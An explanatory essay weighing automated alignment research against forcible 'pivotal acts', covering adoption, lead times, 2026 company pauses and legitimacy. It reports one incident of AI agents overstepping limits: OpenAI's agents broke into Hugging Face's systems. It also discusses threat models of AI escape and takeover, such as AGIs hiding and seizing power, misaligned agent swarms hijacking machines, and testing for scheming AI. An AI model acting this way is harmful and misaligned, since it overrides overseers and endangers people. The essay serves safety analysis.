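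Security can stop outsiders from redirecting the system. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches its threshold. But protection against theft doesn't affect what the company itself does with the models. A developer that wants its automated researchers to work mainly on alignment has to keep assigning them to it, even when the same agents could be building its next product.

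## Would solving alignment end the danger?

Suppose a developer does keep its automated researchers on alignment, and they find a method that works on superintelligence. Somebody else could still build a superintelligence without using it. The phrase "solving alignment" can refer to any of four results:

1. Somebody knows a method for aligning superintelligence.
2. The leading developer uses it.
3. Everyone who can build a superintelligence uses it.
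4. Nobody can cause a catastrophe with AI, by accident or on purpose.

A pivotal act is meant to bring about a world where nobody can cause a catastrophe. Automated alignment research aims to find a way to align AI, so people who favour it also need to explain how finding one would lead to such a world.

### What counts as solving the problem

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets four conditions for a solution. People must build superintelligent agents, be able to get those agents to do their most useful work safely, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions come to dominate the planet.

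Even if one developer met these conditions, humanity could still lose control soon afterwards. A rogue AI might already be loose, or the developer might have too little power compared with more reckless groups. Carlsmith says that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent this, even in the near term. He keeps the definition narrow because he wants to write about the technical problem, and because some ways of making the world stable, such as a lot of top-down control, also frighten him.

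He doesn't require a method that works on the most powerful AI physically possible, or one that works forever. People with a safe superintelligence could ask it for help with those problems. He says that people who never build superintelligent agents "avoid" the alignment problem rather than solve it. A pivotal act by a narrow engineering AI would avoid the problem for as long as the act's effects lasted.

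His definition of losing control excludes deliberate misuse. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI obeys, it hasn't gone rogue, because the cult intended the result.

### What happens after somebody finds a method

Rivals may decide that the method takes too much extra time, money or computing power. Researchers call these added requirements of safety the "alignment tax". If aligning a model doubled the time needed to build it, a developer in a close race would have a strong reason to skip alignment.

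Adoption can be slow even when a fix is cheap. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives an example from computer security in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025). Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

An aligned AI can also follow harmful orders. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers a cult that asks a superintelligence to design and release a deadly virus. His real example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits in Japan by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse, and according to a historian he quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries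 that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

Developers can train a model to refuse these requests, but anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt found it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. Someone who stole a copy of a model could do the same. Publishing an aligned model therefore gives everyone its abilities, along with safeguards they can remove, whereas publishing an alignment method helps other developers make their systems safe.

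Nielsen thinks this makes alignment unstable. He argues that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal that many groups will pursue, whereas people have to reach, and keep revising, an agreement about which truths an AI should withhold. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or rogue machines use it.

### Would somebody attack first?

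Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders instead of acting on good values of their own, because he thinks obedience is easier to build and the people who run AI projects like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, these AGIs won't be able to melt the world's chips. To stop their rivals, the owners would have to break into other projects' computers and then watch the whole world for new projects. They might not dare to try, because the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

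More groups would then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until one group orders its AGI to hide, build factories, become far more intelligent and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round, in which everyone would be better off if nobody attacked but whoever attacks first probably wins. He expects the worst people to attack first, because better people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction.

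The risk of such an attack depends heavily on how many groups could order one. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. With nine groups, the number of nuclear powers, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 9%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 63% in the first year.

A commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a successful first attack would be one. If a pivotal act is too hard, a successful attacker couldn't stop later AIs from displacing it. Herd accepted that the attack and the pivotal act depend on the same abilities, but he worried that decent people would put off using them until the act had become bloodier or somebody worse had acted.

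Two days after publishing the post, Herd revised his forecast. He now thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before such systems spread, even if it was risky, because the alternative was so obviously bad. He hoped they would declare a global moratorium on new AGIs, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values. He thought a few superintelligences under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless somebody found a better way to coordinate.

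On this revised view, solving alignment provides the tool for a pivotal act but doesn't remove the need for one. The forecast depends on how leaders will react to a situation nobody has faced, and Herd asked readers to help him judge how likely leaders were to react well.

### When would a method change the whole situation?

An act is pivotal only if it changes what determines the outcome. Whether an alignment method does that depends on how many developers use it and how well others can defend themselves against developers who don't.

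Suppose ten developers each build one superintelligence. Each system has a 50% chance of being misaligned without the method and a 1% chance with it. The table shows how likely the world is to avoid a catastrophe.

| Developers who use the method | If every misaligned system causes a catastrophe | If defenders stop four out of five misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 35% |
| Five | 3% | 58% |
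| Nine | 46% | 88% |
| All ten | 90% | 98% |

These figures are invented, and they treat the ten systems as independent, although developers who shared a method would also share its flaws. They also leave out the risk that someone orders an aligned system to do harm. But if nobody can stop a misaligned superintelligence, an alignment method achieves little until almost everyone uses it. In this example, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is still below half when nine of the ten developers have adopted the method. Alignment research would then be one of many things needed, and the pivotal step might be persuading or forcing the last developer to adopt the method.

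Good defences make partial adoption much more valuable, and they also help if nobody has the method.

A method could be pivotal without wide adoption if the leading developer were far enough ahead to build an aligned superintelligence that stopped everyone else. But then the superintelligence would carry out the pivotal act, and the research would have made it possible.

### Could many aligned AIs stop a few bad ones?

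Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones are much more powerful overall, because the damage an actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He compares the unaligned system to North Korea, which might have ruled the world if it had had its present weapons 200 years ago, but today is a poor and isolated state.

Barak suggests measuring intelligence roughly by computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. If defenders have 99 times as much as attackers, the attackers are stronger only if each unit they use is worth more than 99 units of defence. Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but he doesn't think the advantage is unlimited. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing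 the same number in many small ones.

This assumes that the side with more resources usually wins a contest between attack and defence. That may be false for some weapons. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilization will by default be devastated. Barak rejects it because he expects aligned superintelligences to discover any such technology first and give people time to prepare. He also points to how quickly governments imposed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

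Nielsen replies that simple weapons can be very hard to defend against, and that nothing guarantees a balance between attack and defence. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse it infected. Discovering a danger first doesn't always give people a remedy, and somebody still has to produce and distribute any remedy they find.

Eli Tyre, in an analysis that Herd quotes, thinks defence would fail and a pivotal act would be necessary if conflict between powerful AIs comes to depend on a technology that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop and use cheaply or quietly. He considers this likely because attackers can choose any weapon that works, so defenders have to cover every kind of attack.

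The comparison with North Korea also supports Barak less than he suggests. Much stronger countries failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They can deter North Korea from using those weapons because its leaders want to survive and have a country to rule. A doomsday cult may not care about retaliation, and a misaligned AI that has hidden copies of itself may have little to fear from it.

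Barak's argument shows that a single misaligned superintelligence need not mean disaster, which undermines any case for a pivotal act that assumes it must. He doesn't claim that people are guaranteed to be safe, and nobody has shown that defence would hold against every technology a superintelligence could find.

### Would a cheap method spread by itself?

Almost nobody wants their own AI to overthrow them, so Carlsmith expects most developers to have some reason to use a method that prevents this. He says others could encourage them by explaining the risks and sharing safety techniques. Customers will also pay for AI that does what they ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has already made chatbots safer and much easier to sell.

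However, commercial demand can take a long time to make a technology safe. Barak notes that airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. He doesn't think AI developers will have that long. The incentive to make AI safe also covers only some of the danger. A dictator who wants an AI that obeys him will adopt a cheap method for making it obey, but he has no such reason to adopt the part that makes it refuse to help him conquer his neighbours.

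A cheap alignment method could greatly reduce the number of accidental catastrophes while making deliberate ones easier. To end the danger, the world would still need defences against the few developers who skip the method and against people who give obedient AIs terrible orders.

### Could aligned AI improve governance?

Carlsmith hopes that people will use safe superintelligence to manage the arrival of more advanced AI. It could help them design the next systems, respond to reckless developers and reach agreements with rivals. He cares more about this help than about benefits such as curing diseases. Herd mentions one possible agreement, in which AGIs whose owners cooperate loosely watch the world for new projects. He doesn't know whether encryption could let them do this without destroying everyone's privacy.

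This reply relies less on defence than Barak's does, because the agreement would stop most attacks before anyone could prepare them. But defence would still have to hold until enough countries had agreed, and the parties would need to detect a hidden project early. If one group could secretly prepare a decisive attack in a few weeks, even excellent advice on treaties might come too late.

Nielsen points out that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if they had learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. Courts, democracy and the separation of powers helped prevent it. But societies developed these institutions over thousands of years, and he thinks it would be foolish to assume they can adapt to superintelligence fast enough.

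### Doubts about the research plan itself

The argument so far assumes that automated research finds an alignment method in time. Barak doubts that it would if developers planned to build an expert AI scientist, have it solve alignment and only then deploy AGI. He doesn't expect a gap between the arrival of such a scientist and the wide use of powerful agents, because AI's abilities are uneven and many companies in many countries deploy whatever is useful as soon as it works. By the time AI is a superhuman safety researcher, he expects people to be using it throughout society, including where it could do great harm.

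Events up to late 2026 fit this prediction. Companies were selling agents that could operate computers while automated researchers still did badly on open-ended questions.

Barak also argues that safety will take many layers of protection, not one insight, and that people have to build some of those layers beforehand. Finding a flaw in a program doesn't help much unless its developer already has a secure way to send out a fix. A commenter replied that an AI scientist could produce many insights. That is a fair answer, and Leike did imagine automated researchers doing millions of small tasks, but more insights still wouldn't protect a system that nobody can update.

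He proposes instead that developers spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at all times, including monitoring and protection as well as research. They would use AI for other things before alignment was finished, but wouldn't postpone safety until an AI scientist arrived.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, rejects the idea of a finished solution. He argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may influence what they come to want. Even if the target were fixed, he argues, nobody could guarantee in general that a complex system would always meet it. He cites a proof that for AI systems general enough to run any program, no procedure can always decide whether they meet an alignment standard on every possible input.

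Proofs like this concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. He adds that rare failures still matter at scale. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If AIs carried out a billion tasks a day and failed at the same rate, about 60 tasks would fail every day, though most of these failures might do little harm.

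His third claim is that well-aligned individual AIs can still cause harm together. In one study he cites, Shen and colleagues (2026) used models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude. Groups of these agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what truly aligned agents would do.

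Großmann's first two claims are a stronger objection to a permanent, guaranteed solution than to Carlsmith's goal, which doesn't require AI that shares everyone's values or can never fail. People may disagree about values and still agree that an AI must not seize power. Großmann's third claim is a more serious objection to the research plan, because it implies that the world might still be unsafe even if everyone used a good method.

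His concession about narrow goals could support a pivotal act, since MIRI wanted an AI with one bounded task. But a worldwide act would take place in an open environment, where he thinks general guarantees are unavailable. He recommends investing in stronger institutions now instead of waiting for alignment to be solved.

### A pivotal act may not buy much time

Stopping every rival may not give the people in charge time to think. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes a scenario much like Arbital's scenario of fifty scanned researchers. A limited AI uploads a group of people who have made themselves more intelligent, protects them completely from competing projects and lets them work for as long as they like. But a majority of the group can vote to launch a more powerful AI that acts on its own judgement, or to take away some members' votes.

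The group has been improving its members in stages, trying each new version on only a quarter of them. The members with the newest version realize that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they will probably take away these members' votes. This gives the members with the newest version a strong reason to get the powerful AI launched at once, while they can still influence its design. They are also the group's most capable members, so they may persuade everyone else to hurry.

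The goal they choose for that AI could have a flaw that nobody has found. The post gives the real example of a proposal to have an AI act on a compromise between everyone's idealized wishes, which would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others. The proposal was fairly prominent for years before anybody noticed this. The post argues that being good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal doesn't make people good at finding flaws in that goal.

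The post recognizes that this scenario is improbable, because every added detail makes it less likely. But the same logic applies to ordinary politics. In another version, voters control the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch the powerful one. Suppose 70% favour a particular design and their share falls by half a percentage point each year. They will lose the power to launch it in less than seven years, so they may launch it before anyone has examined the design properly.

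The post shows that having no competitors doesn't guarantee plenty of time. That doesn't mean a pivotal act would usually leave little time, since people under internal pressure may still have longer than people who also face a rival about to build a dangerous AI. However long the people in charge have, they must still solve alignment before they can safely build anything much more powerful than the AI that carried out the act.

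### Postponed or unnecessary?

Automated alignment research would make a pivotal act unnecessary if nearly everyone adopted the alignment method it produced and defenders could handle the remaining threats, including people with bad intentions and obedient AIs. Both conditions would be easier to meet if fewer groups could build superintelligence.

If cheap or secret attacks defeat any affordable defence, research can only postpone the need for a pivotal act. Somebody would still have to stop every reckless developer and murderous owner, and an alignment method can't do that. An international agreement that countries enforced with the help of aligned AI could have the same effect as a pivotal act, so one developer wouldn't have to act alone.

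Nobody knows which of these worlds is more likely, since the answer depends on weapons and defences that don't exist yet. Planners therefore shouldn't count on research to make an act of this kind unnecessary, but they can reasonably hope that it will improve the options. People with an aligned superintelligence might find a less violent way to stop dangerous projects than any known today, or learn that defences are good enough that the projects don't need to be stopped. They would have to do this before somebody else built a misaligned superintelligence.

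## How much lead time does each plan need?

Lead time is how long the leading developer can work before a rival reaches the same dangerous level of capability. Both plans require the leader to do slow, careful work while other developers catch up. The research plan could need a much longer lead than a pivotal act, because the lead must last until AI and people have finished the alignment work rather than until a single act has succeeded.

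### Two schedules

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that in the best case, three months to two years would pass between the first AGIs and the spread of their code. This estimate assumed that people had already solved many of the social problems. In that time, the leading project would have to finish aligning its system, check its plan and carry out the pivotal act.

That leaves little time for basic research. Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, and said that anyone who had it could build even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Without the textbook, people would have to discover enough of those methods themselves before the AGI code spread. A pivotal-act project would therefore need to do most of its alignment research before it had an AGI. However, it would need its lead only once, because a successful act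 would stop other projects from catching up.

The research plan depends on the time between the first useful AI researcher and the first AI that nobody can control. Suppose the leader gets a useful AI researcher three months before its nearest rival, and any developer working at full speed then needs another nine months to build an uncontrollable AI. If the leader stops making its AI more capable, it has twelve months for alignment before the rival builds something uncontrollable. If the leader keeps racing, it builds the uncontrollable AI itself after nine months, so its lead adds no time for alignment.

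The nine months could also shrink, because automated researchers can speed up capabilities work too. If they make it twenty times faster, five years of ordinary progress takes three months.

### Ten years of alignment research

Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at today's pace, and AI does that work twenty times faster. It would then take six months. But some of the work may not get any faster, because people have to review results and some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. If this is a fifth of the work, it still takes two years. The other eight years of work take about five months, so the total is about 29 months.

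The last column of the table gives the time still missing if the leader has a rival three months behind.

| Share of work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up of the rest | Time for ten years of work | Missing after a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| None | 40 times | 3 months | None |
| 2% | 20 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 20 times | 29 months | 26 months |
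| 20% | 100 times | 25 months | 22 months |

The missing time could come from a naturally slow stage between useful AI researchers and uncontrollable AI, like the nine months above, or from a deliberate slowdown. Yudkowsky's longest interval, two years, would be enough for the six-month version of the research but not for the 29-month version.

Faster AI saves little time once the fifth of the work that AI can't speed up takes most of the remaining time. Making the AI another five times faster would save only four months, and even infinitely fast AI would leave two years of work. A developer would save more time by reducing the share that AI can't speed up, for instance by hiring reviewers or finding experiments that produce results sooner.

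People could also review the research while it continues, as Carlsmith suggests, so that more of the slow work happens in parallel. If half of the slow work is review done this way, the total falls from 29 months to about 17. Somebody would still have to finish the review before approving a more capable successor, so not all of it can overlap with other work.

Nobody knows whether ten years is the right starting figure. If it is really two, AI that is twenty times faster could finish in under six months, even with the fifth of the work that it can't speed up. If it is fifty, a three-month lead over a rival would barely help, because the leader would still need another decade.

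### How far ahead are the leaders?

Leads between AI developers are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the top American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Epoch AI found in 2026 that the median lead at the top of its capabilities index lasted about seven weeks, and that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind. To fit ten years of alignment research into seven weeks, AI would have to speed up all of it about 75 times.

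Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to that estimate because Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush to release theirs.

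This is one reason a lead on benchmarks is only a rough guide to lead time. A company that looks second on a public leaderboard may already have the best model but not have released it. Another reason is that an index averages many abilities, and the lead in the ones that matter most here may differ from the average. China appears to be closest to the United States in agentic coding, where an AI writes and tests software by itself. An AI needs that skill to help build its successor, so the US lead in automating AI research may be shorter than seven months.

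Benchmarks also can't measure how close a developer is to building an AI that nobody can control, because nobody knows what score would indicate one. If somebody steals the leading developer's model, the lead can disappear without any research by rivals.

Chinese companies keep up with American ones partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they can also copy methods that others have already paid to discover. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the leading American companies' roughly sixteen-to-one advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The leader's effective lead therefore depends partly on how much it releases.

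### What a close race does to each plan

A short lead tempts a pivotal-act project to act before it is ready. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of working now and would have an 85% chance after six more months of preparation. If there is a 10% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during those six months, the project should wait, because its overall chance of success rises to about 77%. If a shorter lead raises the chance of catastrophe to 40%, waiting lowers the overall chance of success to 51%, so the project would act at once, even though its plan is 40% likely to fail.

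In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk from rivals exceeds about 29%. But the project would have to guess that risk, and its rivals would have good reason to hide their progress. A project that overestimates that progress could launch a badly prepared pivotal act against a danger that was still years away.

Herd expects the first groups with obedient AGI to take this kind of risk. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he argues that a government is more likely than a company to go through with a pivotal act, but that its attempt is also more likely to escalate to nuclear war. More preparation could reduce that danger, but a race takes away the time to prepare.

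A research project under the same pressure can accept weaker evidence. In the earlier example of ten safety tests, replacing half with tests based on a different assumption cut the chance of missing a scheming AI from 2.4% to 0.27%. If designing the new tests took four months and a rival was three months behind, the developer might decide that 2.4% was good enough. Or it might move computing power from alignment to capabilities to protect its lead, and plan to return to alignment later.

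Developers face pressure to hurry with every new generation of models. A developer that spends one month longer than its rival checking each new model uses up a three-month lead in three generations. An automated alignment research project may have to resist this pressure for years, while a pivotal-act project has to resist it only until it acts.

Companies already make these decisions with poor information. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It now plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If others did the same, developers would have less reason to think a rival was about to overtake them,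 though a company that learned it was behind might speed up.

Carlsmith also thinks the promise of AI help with safety could give an excuse to companies that want to push ahead, and could make people complacent about how much work remains for humans. He still favours the plan, because he wants people to separate whether an approach works from how others might misuse the idea.

### One company slowing down

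The simplest way for the leading developer to gain time is to wait, but a company that pauses alone can lose its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This protects the company from falling behind without making AI safer, but it also makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest and other developers are also skimping on safety.

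Such conditions exist because a laboratory that pauses while its competitors continue falls behind without making the world much safer, according to a report that Fudan University summarizes. The report favours a pause that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would begin together, with a way to verify that all of them had stopped.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, although no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later said this pause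 had come at a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported the details:

- Pretraining moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough.
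- More than 100 further employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several senior leaders of capabilities work.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that aims to make future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is much less substantial compared with the work. At the pace in the 29-month example, AI and people together do about six months' worth of today's alignment research in six weeks, and the example requires ten years' worth. The delay is also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

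The 14-day rule may be more useful as a model for the research plan than as a source of time. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so for two weeks Anthropic's best AI researcher can work on safety but not on its own successor. The plan needs a longer interval of the same kind. At the example's pace, 14 days would produce about two months of today's alignment research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either measure, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. But the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. In a filing for its stock market listing in October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

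The newsletter has a better example of how waiting shortens a lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can do that only a few times before it has no lead left.

### Slowing down together

If every leading developer slows at the same rate, nobody has to give up a lead. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once don't exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools,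 but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The copy with 1,171 signatures includes one from John Schulman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks current models are worth studying for this purpose, but that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on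 bacteria.

His argument about timing fits the research plan well. A year of delay is worth more once AI can do useful alignment research, because that year then produces more of it. But waiting until then is risky, since capabilities research is speeding up too. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

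He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, in response, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But an endorsement doesn't commit a company to any particular delay, and Anthropic was still accelerating that autumn, according to METR.

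By November, Amodei wanted a federal law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for it. Every frontier company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. At the pace in the 29-month example, 90 days of alignment work by the newest model would be worth about a year of today's research. If the law applied to each generation of models, each wait would add to that total.

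OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, and developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Under a rule like this, the missing months in the table would matter less, because progress would depend on evidence instead of the date. But the rule would have to bind every serious rival, and someone would have to decide what evidence was good enough.

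### China and the size of the lead

Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely and has great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the concern about authoritarian states is a weak objection to a pause, because he believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and there are ways to manage the risk. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone.

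Some kinds of American slowdown would help China more than others. If American companies used less computing power, or less AI in their research, they would lose part of their lead, though ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to lose all of it. If they kept building models but released them six months later, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or grow.

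Releasing models later would not slow capabilities research inside the leading companies, so it would give alignment research more time only if those companies also delayed building their next generation of models. But a developer that keeps its models private can pause for longer before a rival catches up. The drawbacks are that a rival that gets less help from American models may invest more in its own methods, and the public would learn less about what the leading systems can do.

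Governments could also widen the lead by restricting what rivals can buy. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. Both plans could use the extra months. But export controls don't slow a rival in the same country, and American companies are closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese competitors.

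### Why the research plan still needs restraint

Carlsmith calls capability restraint "still extremely important" even with automated alignment research, because a developer might get an alignment MVP and then run out of time to use it, or get one too late because it didn't prepare enough. He argues that trying to do a huge amount of alignment research in the middle of an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would be very valuable.

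He still wants to automate the research because he doubts that people can achieve extreme restraint, such as a long global pause. In the worked example, humans alone would need almost ten years beyond a three-month lead. AI that speeds up four-fifths of the work reduces the extra time to 26 months. Amodei's two extra years would cover nearly all of that, while Anthropic's six-week delay would cover about one-seventeenth.

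AI could also help enforce a slowdown, for example by monitoring how developers use their chips. Carlsmith warns that military use of AI for this purpose could be unusually dangerous. A government that used AI this way to stop other countries' projects would be attempting something close to a pivotal act, and its AI would need to be as reliable as a pivotal act requires.

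## Who could legitimately carry out either plan?

A government would need a strong justification for using AI to shut down another country's AI projects. A private group would need an even stronger one for doing this to every other project on Earth, because nobody elected it and the people affected could not refuse or appeal.

Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) is about plans of this kind, in which a company with a safe AGI forcibly shuts down all the others. By "forcibly", Critch means violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. The company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or demonstrate a weapon and then bargain. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such a plan, though he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to.

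He agrees that one safe AGI wouldn't stop another project from building an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group must therefore stop the others itself. A company will probably develop AI with other surprising abilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology.

### Harm from the intention alone

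Critch argues that a project's plan for a pivotal act does damage during the years before the project can carry it out, even if the act never happens.

Rivals will hear about a planned pivotal act, if only from people who leave the project. They will expect an attack on their property and may fear for their safety, since disabling hardware could go wrong and hurt people. That fear will make them race harder and take more risks. Other institutions will also be reluctant to work with a group that treats the rest of the world as an adversary.

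The project's managers have to hire people willing to break into other companies for the greater good. As the staff grows and colleagues know each other less well, they may start to suspect anyone with more ordinary opinions of planning to defect. A chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these employees might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. Once the project has a powerful system, people who have waited years to make a difference will find it hard to wait longer.

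These are predictions about how people behave, and Critch doesn't test them against a real project. One critic replied that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without showing that it is harder than getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that the critic was still judging the act by itself and ignoring what it takes to prepare it.

### Many institutions instead of one

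Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI leaks onto the internet, but he objects to AGI companies planning to do it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. The change would then come in stages, and no single group would look like a threat to everyone else.

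Yudkowsky asked in a comment who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He argued that Critch's version might be less frightening, but that it is too vague for anyone to tell. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on another country's equipment.

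A pivotal process can therefore be as coercive as a pivotal act. Its main advantage is that more people have to agree before anything happens. Suppose ten organizations could each carry out an act that would be a disaster, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the act is necessary. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If six must agree, the chance falls to about one in 7,000, provided they judge independently.

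The same requirement also blocks necessary acts. If the act is necessary but each organization has only a 40% chance of recognizing this, at least one will act 99% of the time, but at least six will agree only 17% of the time.

Critch and his critics disagree mostly about which of these mistakes is more likely. One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who can't get the United Nations to care. This reader thought people who favour acting alone are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions, rather than making a logical error. Another reader thought any realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. This reader added that a shock can change officials' priorities quickly, which helps most if someone has already prepared a response.

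### The case for acting anyway

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that acting without consent is a very small harm compared with everybody's death. One of them gave the example of a fire brigade, which puts out a fire without holding a vote and lets people decide afterwards what to do with the building. This defender applied the argument only to preventing imminent extinction, not to other urgent problems such as curing cancer.

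If extinction really were imminent and nobody else could prevent it, the emergency would be a good justification for a company to carry out a pivotal act. But unlike a fire brigade, which the public authorised beforehand, the company would have given itself the authority. It would also be acting on a forecast that many experts dispute, whereas a fire is visible to the neighbours.

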